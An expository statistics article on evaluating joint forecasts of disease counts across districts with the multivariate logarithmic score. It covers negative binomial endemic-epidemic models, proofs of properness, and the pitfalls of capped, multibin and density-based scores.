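# Scoring joint forecasts of several counts with the logarithmic score, at short and long horizons

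## Forecasts of several counts and how they are scored

Health agencies publish weekly counts of infectious disease by place, such as new cases of norovirus (a stomach infection) in each district of a city. A joint count forecast gives a probability to every combination of values that such a set of counts could take. Forecasters also make joint forecasts of earthquakes in the cells of a map and of deaths in armed conflict, but much of the method comes from work on disease. The multivariate logarithmic score grades a joint forecast by the probability it gave to the combination that occurred. For many models, this score is hard to compute beyond the next period. A forecaster who scores better than others one week ahead may score worse than them four or eight weeks ahead.

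In *Probabilistic forecasting in infectious disease epidemiology*, Held, Meyer and Bracher (2017) modelled weekly norovirus counts for six age groups in each of Berlin's twelve districts, or 72 counts a week. They argue that forecasts of such data should state their uncertainty as probabilities and reflect the links among the counts, since infections cause later infections, people travel between districts and age groups mix. The counts for all units (districts, age groups, map cells) in one period form a *count vector*. A forecaster's probabilities for all possible count vectors form a joint *predictive distribution*.

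### Joint forecasts, separate forecasts and horizons

If two neighbouring districts each have a 10% chance of more than 20 cases next week, the chance that both pass 20 still depends on how their counts are related. It is 1% if the districts are independent and 10% if their outbreaks always coincide. A hospital that serves both districts would want to know this chance, and a joint predictive distribution gives it. Summing the joint distribution over the counts in one district also gives the separate, or marginal, distribution for the other. The joint distribution can't be worked out from the marginal distributions without an extra assumption about dependence.

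Scores computed one place at a time do not measure correlations between places. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) isolates the joint part of a forecast by shuffling ensembles, which are collections of simulated outcomes for a set of stations. Shuffling the simulated values independently at each station preserves each station's own distribution but destroys the correlations between stations. A score computed station by station is therefore the same before and after the shuffle, however implausible the new combinations are.

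Projects that collect forecasts from many teams have to specify which kind of distribution they want. Hubverse's *Model output*, part of the documentation for software these projects share, lists several options. Teams can submit a distribution that is joint across all locations and future weeks, joint across the weeks for each location, or joint across the locations for each week, or they can submit a separate distribution for every location and week. A forecast of a count vector is joint across locations for a single week.

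The *horizon*, written $h$, is the number of periods between the last data used and the period forecast. With data up to week 20, a forecast for week 21 has horizon 1 and a forecast for week 24 has horizon 4. In the usual test, forecasters refit their model every week on all the data available by then and forecast each horizon up to some limit. Bracher's *hhh4addon*, the guide to a software package for such models, contrasts these rolling forecasts with a path forecast, which starts from one fixed week and uses no later data. A year-long path forecast therefore reaches horizon 52, while rolling one-week-ahead forecasts all have horizon 1.

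### The negative binomial distribution

The simplest distribution for counts is the Poisson, whose variance equals its mean. Disease counts usually vary more than that, because cases come in clusters. The *negative binomial* distribution allows for the extra variation with a second parameter. If the mean is $\lambda$ and the overdispersion parameter is $\psi$, then

$$\text{variance} = \lambda + \psi\lambda^2 .$$

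At $\psi = 0$ this is the Poisson again. With a mean of 10 and $\psi = 0.5$ the variance is 60, against 10 for the Poisson. The probability of a count $y$ is

$$P(Y=y)=\frac{\Gamma(y+1/\psi)}{\Gamma(1/\psi)\,y!}\left(\frac{1}{1+\psi\lambda}\right)^{1/\psi}\left(\frac{\psi\lambda}{1+\psi\lambda}\right)^{y},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

The extra parameter can greatly improve the fit. In *Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Epidemic Phenomena Using the R Package surveillance*, Meyer, Held and Höhle (2014) fitted a model of this type to weekly measles counts from 17 districts in the Weser-Ems region of Germany in 2001 and 2002. They estimated $\psi$ at 2.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.45 to 2.57. The negative binomial model had an AIC of 1957, compared with 2479 for a Poisson version. Lower AIC is better, and the measure includes a penalty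 for each parameter.

### The endemic-epidemic model

The measles model belongs to the endemic-epidemic family, in which the expected count is a background level plus a weighted sum of recent counts in the same and other units. Bracher and Held (2019), in *Endemic-epidemic models with discrete-time serial interval distributions for infectious disease prediction*, write it as follows. Let $Y_{it}$ be the count in district $i$ in week $t$, with $m$ districts in all. Given the past, $Y_{it}$ is negative binomial with overdispersion $\psi_i$ and mean

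$$\lambda_{it} = \nu_{it} + \phi_{it}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{ji}\,Y_{j,t-1},$$

and the counts in different districts are independent of one another *given the past*.

The endemic component $\nu_{it}$ covers infections with no direct link to last week's cases, and the epidemic component covers the rest. The weights $w_{ji}$ divide the influence of district $j$'s cases among all districts, including $j$ itself, and sum to one for each $j$. The factor $\phi_{it}$ sets how strongly those cases affect district $i$. Both $\nu_{it}$ and $\phi_{it}$ can vary seasonally, usually through sine and cosine terms.

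Twelve districts would need 144 weights, too many to estimate reliably one by one. Bracher and Held instead let the weight fall with distance as a power law, $(o_{ji}+1)^{-\rho}$ before rescaling, where $o_{ji}$ is the number of district borders between $j$ and $i$, so only $\rho$ has to be estimated. When the units are age groups, a survey of who meets whom can supply the weights. Held and Meyer (2018) did this for norovirus in Berlin in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*. The counts within one vector can differ greatly in size. Over five seasons, their data contain 326 cases at ages 5 to 14 and 8,335 at 65 and over.

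Last week's counts are often too little to go on. The time from one patient's symptoms to those of the person they infect varies and can exceed a week, and incomplete reporting also stretches the apparent memory of the series. Bracher and Held therefore extend the sum to the past $p$ weeks:

$$\lambda_{it} = \nu_{it} + \phi_{it}\sum_{d=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{m} u_d\, w_{ji}\,Y_{j,t-d},$$

with positive lag weights $u_d$ that sum to one. In one version the weights shrink by a constant factor from each week to the one before it.

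In a hypothetical example with two districts, A and B, the endemic component is 1 in each and $\phi = 0.8$, with three quarters of the weight on a district's own cases and one quarter on its neighbour's. Each case last week adds 0.6 to this week's expected count in its own district and 0.2 in the other. If A had 5 cases last week and B had none, the means are $1 + 0.6\times5 = 4$ in A and $1 + 0.2\times5 = 2$ in B.

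### Why one week ahead is easy and two weeks ahead is not

At horizon 1 last week's counts are known, so the means are known too. Independence given the past then makes the probability of a whole count vector a product of $m$ negative binomial probabilities:

$$f(\mathbf{y}_{t+1}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(Y_{i,t+1}=y_{i,t+1}).$$

With $\psi = 0.5$ in both districts, the probability of 3 cases in A in the example is 0.132, and the probability of 1 case in B is 0.25. The joint probability of that pair is 0.0329.

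The product is exact only for a *plug-in* forecast, which treats the estimated parameters as known. Bracher and Held use plug-in forecasts. If the forecast accounted for uncertainty in $\phi$, the districts would be dependent even one week ahead, because a higher $\phi$ would raise all the means together.

At horizon 2 the means depend on next week's counts, which are still unknown. A high count in A next week raises the expected counts for the following week in both A and B. The model treats the two districts' counts as independent once next week's counts are known, so their correlation at horizon 2 comes entirely from the uncertainty about next week. In the example, the expected counts two weeks ahead are 3.8 and 3.0, and the model's variance formula gives a covariance of 1.92 and a correlation of about 0.14.

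To get the probability of a count vector two weeks ahead, one has to consider every count vector that could occur next week, and add up:

$$f(\mathbf{y}_{t+2}) = \sum_{\mathbf{y}_{t+1}} f(\mathbf{y}_{t+2}\mid\mathbf{y}_{t+1})\,f(\mathbf{y}_{t+1}).$$

Each term is a product that is easy to compute, but there are too many terms to add up. Even if no district could have more than 20 cases, there would be $21^{12}$ possible vectors for twelve districts, about seven quadrillion, and a horizon of three weeks would square that number. Means, variances and covariances still have exact formulas, as Bracher and Held point out, but the full distribution matches no standard one, so they estimate the probability by simulation.

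### The logarithmic score

A *scoring rule* takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat that number as a penalty. A score is *proper* if reporting one's true belief minimises the expected penalty, and *strictly proper* if nothing else does. The *logarithmic score* is strictly proper, which takes a short proof. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. For a count vector,

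$$\text{logS}(\mathbf{y}) = -\ln f(\mathbf{y}).$$

Lower scores are better. An outcome that was given probability 1 scores 0, and one that was given probability 0 scores infinity. The unit is the *nat*, and a difference of one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability. Some publications leave out the minus sign, so higher scores are better, and the sign has to be changed before their scores can be compared with others.

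Scores grow with the number of counts, because each added district lowers the joint probability. Bracher and Held therefore divide by the number of counts, $m$, to get the *standardised score*. A small difference in this score can correspond to a much larger relative difference in joint probability. With twelve districts, a gap of 0.02 is 0.24 nats for the whole vector, so the better forecast gave the observed counts a joint probability about 27% higher.

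For a one-week-ahead plug-in forecast from the endemic-epidemic model, the joint probability is the product of the district probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the standardised score is the average of the $m$ separate district scores, and joint scoring adds nothing. Joint scoring matters when the forecast contains dependence between districts, as this model's forecasts do from two weeks ahead onward.

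Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call a forecaster calibrated when the predictive distributions are statistically consistent with the outcomes, and sharp when those distributions are concentrated, regardless of the outcomes. A forecaster who issues the long-run average distribution every week can be well calibrated without being sharp. A proper score takes both calibration and sharpness into account.

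One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so evaluators average the scores over many forecasts and prefer the lower average. An evaluator could compare the endemic-epidemic forecast for districts A and B with a seasonal baseline, which uses only the time of year and past averages. The baseline has a mean of 2 in each district in both weeks, with the same $\psi$ and no dependence. In the first week A has 3 cases and B has 1. The endemic-epidemic means for the second week, updated with these counts, are 3.0 and 2.2. In the second week A has 1 case and B has none.

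| | Observed (A, B) | Endemic-epidemic: probability | Score | Baseline: probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 3, 1 | 0.0329 | 3.41 | 0.0313 | 3.47 |
| Week 2 | 1, 0 | 0.0435 | 3.13 | 0.0625 | 2.77 |
| Average | | | 3.27 | | 3.12 |
| Average, standardised | | | 1.64 | | 1.56 |

The endemic-epidemic forecast scores slightly better than the baseline in the first week but worse by a larger margin in the second, so the baseline has the better average. Two weeks are too few to choose a model. Bracher and Held averaged scores over 156 weeks in Berlin and still needed a statistical test to judge whether a difference could be due to chance.

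The choice of forecasts to average also matters. Ray and colleagues compared methods for forecasting dengue in San Juan, Puerto Rico, by scores averaged over all horizons from 1 to 52 weeks. Bracher and Held used the same data but averaged scores separately at each horizon from 1 to 8 weeks. A single average over all horizons cannot show that a method is better at one week and worse at six.

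## Why the logarithmic score is proper and what it rewards

Suppose a forecaster believes that next week's count vector has distribution $g$ but reports a different distribution $f$. The logarithmic score is strictly proper because any such $f$ raises her expected score. This holds for vectors of any length, because the proof treats each count vector as one outcome with one probability.

### The proof

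Let $S$ be the set of count vectors that have positive probability under $g$. By the forecaster's own beliefs, reporting $f$ instead of $g$ raises her expected score by

$$D=\sum_{\mathbf{y}\in S} g(\mathbf{y})\,[-\ln f(\mathbf{y})]-\sum_{\mathbf{y}\in S} g(\mathbf{y})\,[-\ln g(\mathbf{y})]=\sum_{\mathbf{y}\in S} g(\mathbf{y})\left[-\ln\frac{f(\mathbf{y})}{g(\mathbf{y})}\right].$$

The last expression is the average of $-\ln(f/g)$ over vectors drawn from $g$. The function $-\ln$ is convex, meaning that it curves upward. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Here the average of the ratio $f/g$ is $\sum_S g\,(f/g)=\sum_S f$, which cannot exceed 1 because $f$ is a probability distribution. So

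$$D\;\ge\;-\ln\sum_{\mathbf{y}\in S} f(\mathbf{y})\;\ge\;0 ,$$

and no report has a lower expected score than $g$.

A tie occurs only if both inequalities are equalities. Because $-\ln$ is strictly convex, the first is an equality only if $f/g$ is the same for every vector in $S$. The second is an equality only if $f$ puts all its probability on $S$. Then $f$ and $g$ differ by a constant factor and both sum to 1 over $S$, so $f=g$. If $f$ gives probability zero to some vector in $S$, then $D$ is infinite and the result still holds.

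Baccetti and Visser (2012), in *Infinite Shannon entropy*, prove the same result, known as the Gibbs inequality, without Jensen's inequality. They start from $x\ln(x/a)+y\ln(y/b)\ge(x+y)\ln\frac{x+y}{a+b}$, which holds for positive $x$, $y$, $a$ and $b$. They apply it repeatedly, merging the outcomes one at a time, until the right side is $1\ln(1/1)=0$.

The standardised score, which is the score divided by the number of districts, is also strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change the best report.

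### The Kullback-Leibler divergence

The quantity $D$ is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, usually written $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f)=\sum g\ln(g/f)$. If $g$ is the distribution that the counts really follow, and not just somebody's belief, the expected score of any forecast $f$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{logS}(f)]=H(g)+\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f),\qquad H(g)=-\sum g\ln g .$$

The *entropy* $H(g)$ is the expected score of a perfect forecaster. It is the same for everyone who forecasts the same counts, so it cancels in the difference between two forecasters' expected scores. In the long run, the forecaster with the smaller divergence from the truth has the lower average score.

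The divergence is not symmetric. If an event has probability 1/4 and the forecast is 1/2, the expected extra score is 0.131 nats. If the event has probability 1/2 and the forecast is 1/4, it is 0.144 nats. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to this in 1998, arguing that the distance between two theories should be the same whichever one is true. The quadratic score has this symmetry, but it has an awkward property when forecasts cover several events at once, discussed below.

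*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that, under mild conditions, every proper score has the same geometry. An honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against her belief, forms a dome. For a fixed report $f$, the expected score is linear in the belief, so its graph is a plane. The plane touches the dome where the belief equals $f$ and is never below it. The gap between them is the amount that reporting $f$ instead of the belief adds to the expected score. For the logarithmic score, the dome is the entropy and the gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The quadratic score has a different dome, and its gap is the sum of squared differences between the believed and reported probabilities.

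All strictly proper scores rank the true distribution best, but they can rank two wrong forecasts differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that no amount of data removes this difference. Every forecast of disease counts is wrong to some degree, so the choice among strictly proper scores matters.

The divergence also gives a more exact form to the idea that a good forecast is both calibrated and sharp. Collect all the weeks in which a forecaster issued the same forecast, and look at how the outcomes in those weeks were actually distributed. Waghmare and Ziegel give a decomposition of the expected score into three terms:

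$$\text{expected score}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

For the logarithmic score, miscalibration is the average divergence between those actual distributions and the forecasts. Discrimination is their average divergence from the long-run distribution of the counts, and uncertainty is the entropy of that long-run distribution. A forecaster who issues the long-run distribution every week has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so her expected score equals the uncertainty. To score better than her, a forecaster has to distinguish some weeks from others, with more discrimination than miscalibration.

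### Why the entropy has to be finite

The proof subtracted one expected score from another, which makes sense only if the honest forecast's expected score is finite. Baccetti and Visser give distributions for which it is infinite, including one with probabilities proportional to $1/(n(\ln n)^2)$ for $n=3,4,5,\dots$ These terms have a finite sum, but the distribution's entropy is infinite. Every forecast, honest or not, would then have an infinite expected score, so a forecaster could not improve theirs by being honest.

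For counts, a finite mean is enough to rule this out. Suppose a count has mean $\mu$, and score it with a geometric distribution of the same mean, $q(y)=\frac{1}{\mu+1}\left(\frac{\mu}{\mu+1}\right)^{y}$. The expected score is

$$\ln(\mu+1)+\mu\ln\frac{\mu+1}{\mu}=(\mu+1)\ln(\mu+1)-\mu\ln\mu ,$$

which is finite. By the Gibbs inequality the entropy cannot be larger. The geometric distribution itself reaches this bound, so it has the highest entropy of any count distribution with mean $\mu$, a fact that *Marton's conjecture in polynomial time* (2026) lists among its preliminaries. With a mean of 5 the bound is 2.70 nats. For a count vector, one can use a separate geometric distribution for each district and add up the bounds. The counts in the endemic-epidemic model have finite means at every finite horizon, so its forecasts meet the condition.

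### Locality

The logarithmic score does not depend on the probabilities of events that could have happened but did not (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2019, *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*). This property is called *locality*.

Locality saves a lot of computation with count vectors. The quadratic score needs the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible vectors, which is infeasible to compute for twelve districts. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* makes the same point with a 64-player knockout tournament, which has $2^{63}$ possible outcomes. For the logarithmic score, a forecaster only has to give a probability for each of the 63 matches as it comes up, and the match scores add up to the tournament's score.

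No other proper score is local when there are more than two possible outcomes. The usual reference for this is Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, a paper on the design of experiments, although McCutcheon credits an earlier proof to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, state the result for discrete outcomes. A score that depends only on the outcome $x$ and its forecast probability $p_x$ is proper exactly when it has the form

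$$a(x)-\lambda\ln p_x,\qquad \lambda>0 .$$

The term $a(x)$ is the same for all forecasters and $\lambda$ only sets the unit.

The logarithm follows from requiring that honest reporting be best. Let the score be a smooth function $s$ of the probability reported for the observed vector, and suppose the forecaster believes two vectors have probabilities $p$ and $q$. If she starts from an honest report and moves a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ from the second vector to the first, her expected score changes by $\varepsilon\,[p\,s'(p)-q\,s'(q)]$. Unless the bracket is zero, a shift in one direction or the other would lower her expected score, and honesty would not be best. So $p\,s'(p)=q\,s'(q)$ for all $p$ and $q$ that add up to less than 1. Then $p\,s'(p)$ is constant, so $s$ must be a multiple of $\ln p$ plus a constant. McCutcheon proves that the result holds without assuming that $s$ is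 smooth.

With only two outcomes, $q$ is always $1-p$, so the condition is much weaker. For example, the quadratic score $(1-p)^2$ satisfies it, because $p\,s'(p)=-2p(1-p)$ stays the same when $p$ and $1-p$ are swapped.

Gneiting and Raftery show that using the probability itself as the reward, without the logarithm, is improper, though it looks just as natural. A forecaster who believes three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 expects a reward of $0.25+0.09+0.04=0.38$ if she reports those probabilities, but 0.5 if she claims to be certain of the first outcome.

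### Should near misses earn credit?

Because the logarithmic score is local, a forecast gets no credit for probability placed near the outcome. If 8 cases occur, a forecaster who was confident of 9 scores the same as one who was confident of 90, provided both gave the same probability to 8. Meteorologists in particular have often preferred scores that are *sensitive to distance*. The best known is the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the forecast's cumulative probabilities with a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value. The energy and variogram scores apply related ideas to vectors.

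Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give an example in which the logarithmic score and the weighted interval score rank two forecasts differently. Both forecasts are negative binomial distributions. F has mean 60 and standard deviation 31, and G has mean 80 and standard deviation 26.8. The observed count is 190, far above both means. F has the better logarithmic score, 9.37 against 9.69, because its wider spread gives 190 a slightly higher probability. G has the better weighted interval score, which approximates the continuous ranked probability score, at 88.9 against 105.3 by the figures in their *Correction* (2022). If the count were the number of hospital beds needed, a planner preparing for the 95% quantile would have provided 118 beds using F and 128 using G, both far too few, though G would have been more useful.

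The case for locality is strongest when the aim is to find out which model describes the data better. The difference between two models' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data, and a Bayesian multiplies the odds between the models by that same ratio. A score that isn't local can favour the model that gave the data the lower probability. McCutcheon adds a thought experiment in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but they disagree about the chance that the die would show a six. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. The quadratic score still gives Amy and Beatrice different results because they disagreed about the die.

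The thought experiment is less convincing for counts than for coins and dice, because the probabilities given to nearby counts are also relevant. If 190 cases occur, a forecaster who expected about 190 understood the outbreak better than one who expected about 60, whatever probability each gave to exactly 190. The logarithmic score ignores the probabilities of nearby counts, but this is usually a mild problem with a smooth family such as the negative binomial, where a distribution that gives high probability to 189 and 191 also gives high probability to 190. The problem becomes serious in the far tails, as in the hospital example. Bracher and colleagues cite the decision theorist Robert Winkler, who held that local scores suit inference and distance-sensitive scores suit many decisions. Krüger and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two kinds of score "appears ultimately subjective".

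### What dependence between districts is worth

The logarithmic score of a joint forecast splits exactly into the scores of its marginal distributions $f_i$ and a term for dependence:

$$-\ln f(\mathbf{y})=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[-\ln f_i(y_i)\right]-\ln\frac{f(\mathbf{y})}{\prod_i f_i(y_i)} .$$

The dependence term lowers the score if the forecast gave the observed combination a higher probability than it would have had under independence, and raises the score if the probability was lower.

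Now suppose that the counts really follow $g$, with marginals $g_i$, and that a forecaster gets every marginal right but treats the districts as independent. She reports $\prod_i g_i$, and her expected extra score is

$$T=\mathrm{KL}\Big(g\,\Big\|\,\prod_i g_i\Big)=\sum_i H(g_i)-H(g).$$

This quantity is called the *total correlation*. It is zero if the districts are independent and positive otherwise, and for two districts it equals the mutual information. If the marginals $f_i$ are wrong as well, the costs simply add up:

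$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(g\,\Big\|\,\prod_i f_i\Big)=T+\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(g_i\,\|\,f_i).$$

A forecaster who assumes independence can improve her marginals as much as she likes, but she will never recover $T$.

Two districts that share an unknown rate make a good example. Nature draws a rate from an exponential distribution with mean 5, and each district's count is then Poisson with that rate, independently of the other. An outbreak that affects both districts, and whose size is unknown in advance, would behave like this. Each count on its own is geometric with mean 5, so

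$$g_i(y)=\tfrac16\left(\tfrac56\right)^{y}.$$

For the pair, the total $n=a+b$ is geometric with mean 10, and each of the $n$ cases is equally likely to fall in either district:

$$g(a,b)=\tfrac{1}{11}\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^{n}\binom{n}{a}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{n}.$$

For 8 cases in each district, the joint forecast gives $g(8,8)=0.0909\times0.2176\times0.1964=0.0039$, a score of 5.55. The product of the marginals gives the pair a probability of only 0.0015 and scores 6.50. The product depends on the counts only through their sum, so it also scores 6.50 for 2 cases in one district and 14 in the other. The joint forecast scores 10.23 for these counts, because such an uneven split of 16 cases is very unlikely when both districts have the same rate.

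| Observed counts | Joint forecast | Product of marginals |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 5.55 | 6.50 |
| 2 and 14 | 10.23 | 6.50 |
| Average, if the districts share a rate | 4.89 | 5.41 |
| Average, if they are independent | 6.66 | 5.41 |

The joint forecast gains 0.95 nats on the even pair and loses 3.73 on the lopsided one. If the counts really do share a rate, however, the even pair is about 107 times as likely as the lopsided one, and the average gain over all possible pairs is 0.52 nats, which is the total correlation.

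The joint score can also be computed one district at a time, since $-\ln g(a,b)=-\ln g(a)-\ln g(b\mid a)$. If the first district has 8 cases, the forecast mean for the second is 7.5, and a count of 8 in the second scores 2.30, compared with 3.25 under the marginal forecast. If the first has 2 cases, the forecast mean for the second is only 2.5, and a count of 14 scores 8.07 instead of 4.34. The total correlation is therefore also the average improvement in one district's score from knowing the other's count.

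The last row of the table shows what happens when the forecast assumes dependence that isn't there. If the districts are independent, with the same marginals, the shared-rate forecast loses 1.25 nats on average, more than twice what it gains when its assumption is right. A joint forecast scores better only if its dependence is about right.

The quadratic score does not split this way. McCutcheon compares two forecasters who regard rain in New York and rain in Tokyo as independent. The first gives each city a probability of 1/2, the second gives New York 1/3 and Tokyo 4/5, and it rains in both. Lower scores are better. Adding the quadratic scores for the two cities puts the second forecaster ahead, 0.484 to 0.5, but scoring the four combinations of rain and no rain jointly puts the first ahead, 0.75 to 0.844. With the logarithmic score, the second forecaster is ahead by 1.32 to 1.39 either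 way.

### Zero probabilities and two improper remedies

If the observed vector had forecast probability zero in even a single week, the average score is infinite. Selten said this treats a zero as "an unforgivable sin", and complained more generally that the score is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. When an outcome occurs, the penalty is 11.5 nats if its forecast probability was $10^{-5}$ and 23.0 nats if it was $10^{-10}$, though a forecaster may have no good reason to prefer either probability.

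McCutcheon defends the infinite penalty. Someone who gave an event zero probability would accept any bet against it, at any odds, and the penalty for very small probabilities is modest, at about 28 nats for a one-in-a-trillion event. As for Selten's wider complaint, an error in the probability of a freak outcome has little effect on the average score, because such outcomes hardly ever occur. Nearly all count vectors have tiny probabilities, but a forecaster has reasons to choose one tiny probability over another, since each is a product of ordinary probabilities for one district after another.

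An infinite penalty is fair to forecasters who deliberately assign zero probability to an outcome that then occurs, but many zeros are accidental. For example, a team might leave out a range of counts that seemed too high to matter. It can protect itself by mixing a little of a very broad distribution into its forecast. With a weight of 1%, the mixture can't worsen the score by more than about 0.01 nats in any week, and the score stays finite wherever the broad distribution is positive. The score remains proper because the scoring rule hasn't changed.

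The FluSight influenza competitions in the United States instead capped the logarithmic score at 10, which Bracher and colleagues note makes it improper. Under this cap, any outcome with a forecast probability below $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000, gets the same score as one with probability zero. A forecaster can therefore take probability away from such outcomes without raising her score, and put it where it can still lower her score.

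Capping the score at 10 can reward a forecaster for ruling out most of the count vectors she believes possible. Suppose she considers 100,000 vectors equally likely. If she reports this honestly, each vector scores 11.5, which the cap reduces to 10, so she scores 10 whatever happens. If she instead spreads her probability evenly over only $k$ of them, she scores $\ln k$ when one of those occurs and 10 otherwise. Her expected score is lowest, at 9.92, when $k$ is about 8,100 and she gives no probability to the other 92%. A forecast for twelve districts with a standardised score of 1.6, about the level in the earlier two-district example, has a joint score of 19, so a cap at 10 would apply in most weeks.

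The second remedy gives credit for near misses by adding up the probabilities of the observed bin and its neighbours before taking the logarithm. With a tolerance of $d$ bins on either side, this *multibin* score is

$$-\ln\sum_{i=-d}^{d}p_{y+i}.$$

FluSight used the multibin logarithmic score until the 2018/19 season because organisers wanted to measure accuracy at a practically relevant level. Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, shows how a forecaster can exploit it. Suppose she is sure that an influenza season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5, with equal probability. Her score is the negative logarithm of the total probability she gave to weeks within one week of the actual peak, so lower is better. If she reports her forecast honestly, she scores $-\ln(2/3)=0.405$ when the peak comes in week 3 or 5 and 0 when it comes in week 4, for an expected score of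 0.270. If she claims to be certain of week 4, she scores 0 in all three cases, because each possible peak is within one week of week 4.

Bracher explains that the multibin score equals the ordinary logarithmic score of a blurred forecast, minus the constant $\ln(2d+1)$. Blurring replaces each probability by the average over its neighbourhood. Since the ordinary score is strictly proper, the forecaster does best if the *blurred* version of her report matches her belief, so the report must be sharper than the belief. It may even peak in a different place. In another of Bracher's examples, the forecaster believes that week 2 has a probability of 60%, with the rest spread over weeks 3 to 6. Her best report gives week 2 zero probability and week 3 about 91%.

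Bracher also applied the same optimisation to real forecasts by a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory for the 2016/17 season, and the average multibin score improved for all seven quantities the team had forecast. For influenza activity one week ahead, it fell from 0.30 to 0.19. The altered forecasts consisted of separate spikes with gaps between them, which would be of little use to a health agency. Bracher doubts that any team cheated on purpose, but a team that tunes its model for the best multibin score on past seasons could end up with overconfident forecasts without noticing. In a joint forecast for twelve districts, a tolerance of one case in each district would pool up to $3^{12}=531{,}441$ vectors.

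### Densities and probabilities

Some forecasters model counts with continuous distributions, such as the normal, and report a probability density. A density is probability per unit of measurement. Unlike a probability, it can exceed 1, which makes its logarithmic score negative. Waghmare and Ziegel define the logarithmic score relative to a reference measure. For counts, this measure is the number of possible values in a set, and for continuous quantities it is length, area or volume. Scores that use different reference measures are not comparable.

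If a normal forecast has mean 8 and standard deviation 0.3, and 8 cases occur, the density at 8 is 1.33 and the score is −0.29. The forecast probability of the interval from 7.5 to 8.5 is 0.904, which gives a score of 0.10. With a standard deviation of 3, the two scores are nearly equal, at 2.018 and 2.022. Using the density in place of the probability is therefore an easy mistake to overlook in wide forecasts, and it matters most in sharp ones.

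The logarithmic score of a density also depends on the unit. In a district of 300,000 people, one case per 100,000 corresponds to 3 cases. If a team converts its density from cases to cases per 100,000, the density triples and the score falls by 1.10 nats, although the forecast is the same. Across twelve such districts, the joint score falls by 13.2 nats. Probabilities of whole counts do not depend on the unit.

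A forecaster can also exploit the confusion deliberately. Suppose she gives 8 cases a probability of 10% and reports this as a narrow density spike with a standard deviation of 0.001. The density at 8 is then about 40, for a score of −3.69, whereas the score for a probability of 10% is 2.30. Each time she halves the width of the spike, she improves her score by another 0.69 nats. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a forecasting challenge at a workshop in Southampton in 2005, where the forecast quantities took discrete values. One solution they mention is to restrict forecasts to the values that can occur. For counts, that means integrating the density over an interval around each whole number and assigning all probability below 0.5 to a count of zero. A joint density must be integrated over a box around each count vector, and the resulting probabilities are then comparable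 with those from a count model.

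## What theory says about scores at longer horizons

A forecast's expected score consists of the entropy of the counts and the forecast's Kullback-Leibler divergence from their true distribution. The entropy never falls as the horizon lengthens. The divergence can shrink faster for one forecaster than for another, which can change their ranking.

### The best attainable score

Let $\mathbf{Y}_{t+h}$ be the count vector $h$ weeks after week $t$, and let $g_h$ be its true distribution given all counts up to week $t$. The entropy of $g_h$, averaged over all the pasts that could have led up to week $t$, is the *conditional entropy* $H(\mathbf{Y}_{t+h}\mid\text{past}_t)$. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, gives the corresponding split for a forecaster who knows only those counts and issues $f_h$:

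$$\mathbb{E}[\text{logS}(f_h)]=H(\mathbf{Y}_{t+h}\mid\text{past}_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(g_h\,\|\,f_h)\big].$$

The conditional entropy is therefore a floor, and only $g_h$ reaches it.

In a *stationary* process, whose probabilities do not depend on the date, this floor cannot fall as the horizon grows:

$$H(\mathbf{Y}_{t+h+1}\mid\text{past}_t)=H(\mathbf{Y}_{t+h}\mid\text{past}_{t-1})\;\ge\;H(\mathbf{Y}_{t+h}\mid\text{past}_t).$$

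The equality only shifts the calendar by a week. The inequality holds because a forecaster with an extra week of data could ignore it, so the extra data can't make her best expected score worse.

Disease counts are seasonal, so they are not stationary. A January forecast for July, when norovirus is rare, may have a better expected score than a January forecast for February. But the inequality compares two forecasts of the same week, so it holds without stationarity. If an evaluator averages over the same target weeks at every horizon, the floor can't fall as the horizon grows.

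A baseline that ignores recent counts, but has the right distribution for the time of year, has expected score $H(\mathbf{Y}_{t+h})$. The correct model's lead over it is

$$I_h=H(\mathbf{Y}_{t+h})-H(\mathbf{Y}_{t+h}\mid\text{past}_t),$$

which is the mutual information between the past and the count vector $h$ weeks ahead. DelSole and Tippett (2017), in *Predictability in a changing climate*, use the same measure for weather and climate. They put the annual cycle in the baseline, so a forecaster gets no credit for predicting that summer will be warmer than winter.

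Mutual information is an average, and the lead in a particular week can be much larger. Kleeman's *Information Theory and Dynamical System Predictability* gives the example of a place where the temperature averages 20°C, with a standard deviation of 5°C. If a forecast of 30°C with the same standard deviation is correct, its expected lead is 2 nats, even though it is no narrower than the baseline.

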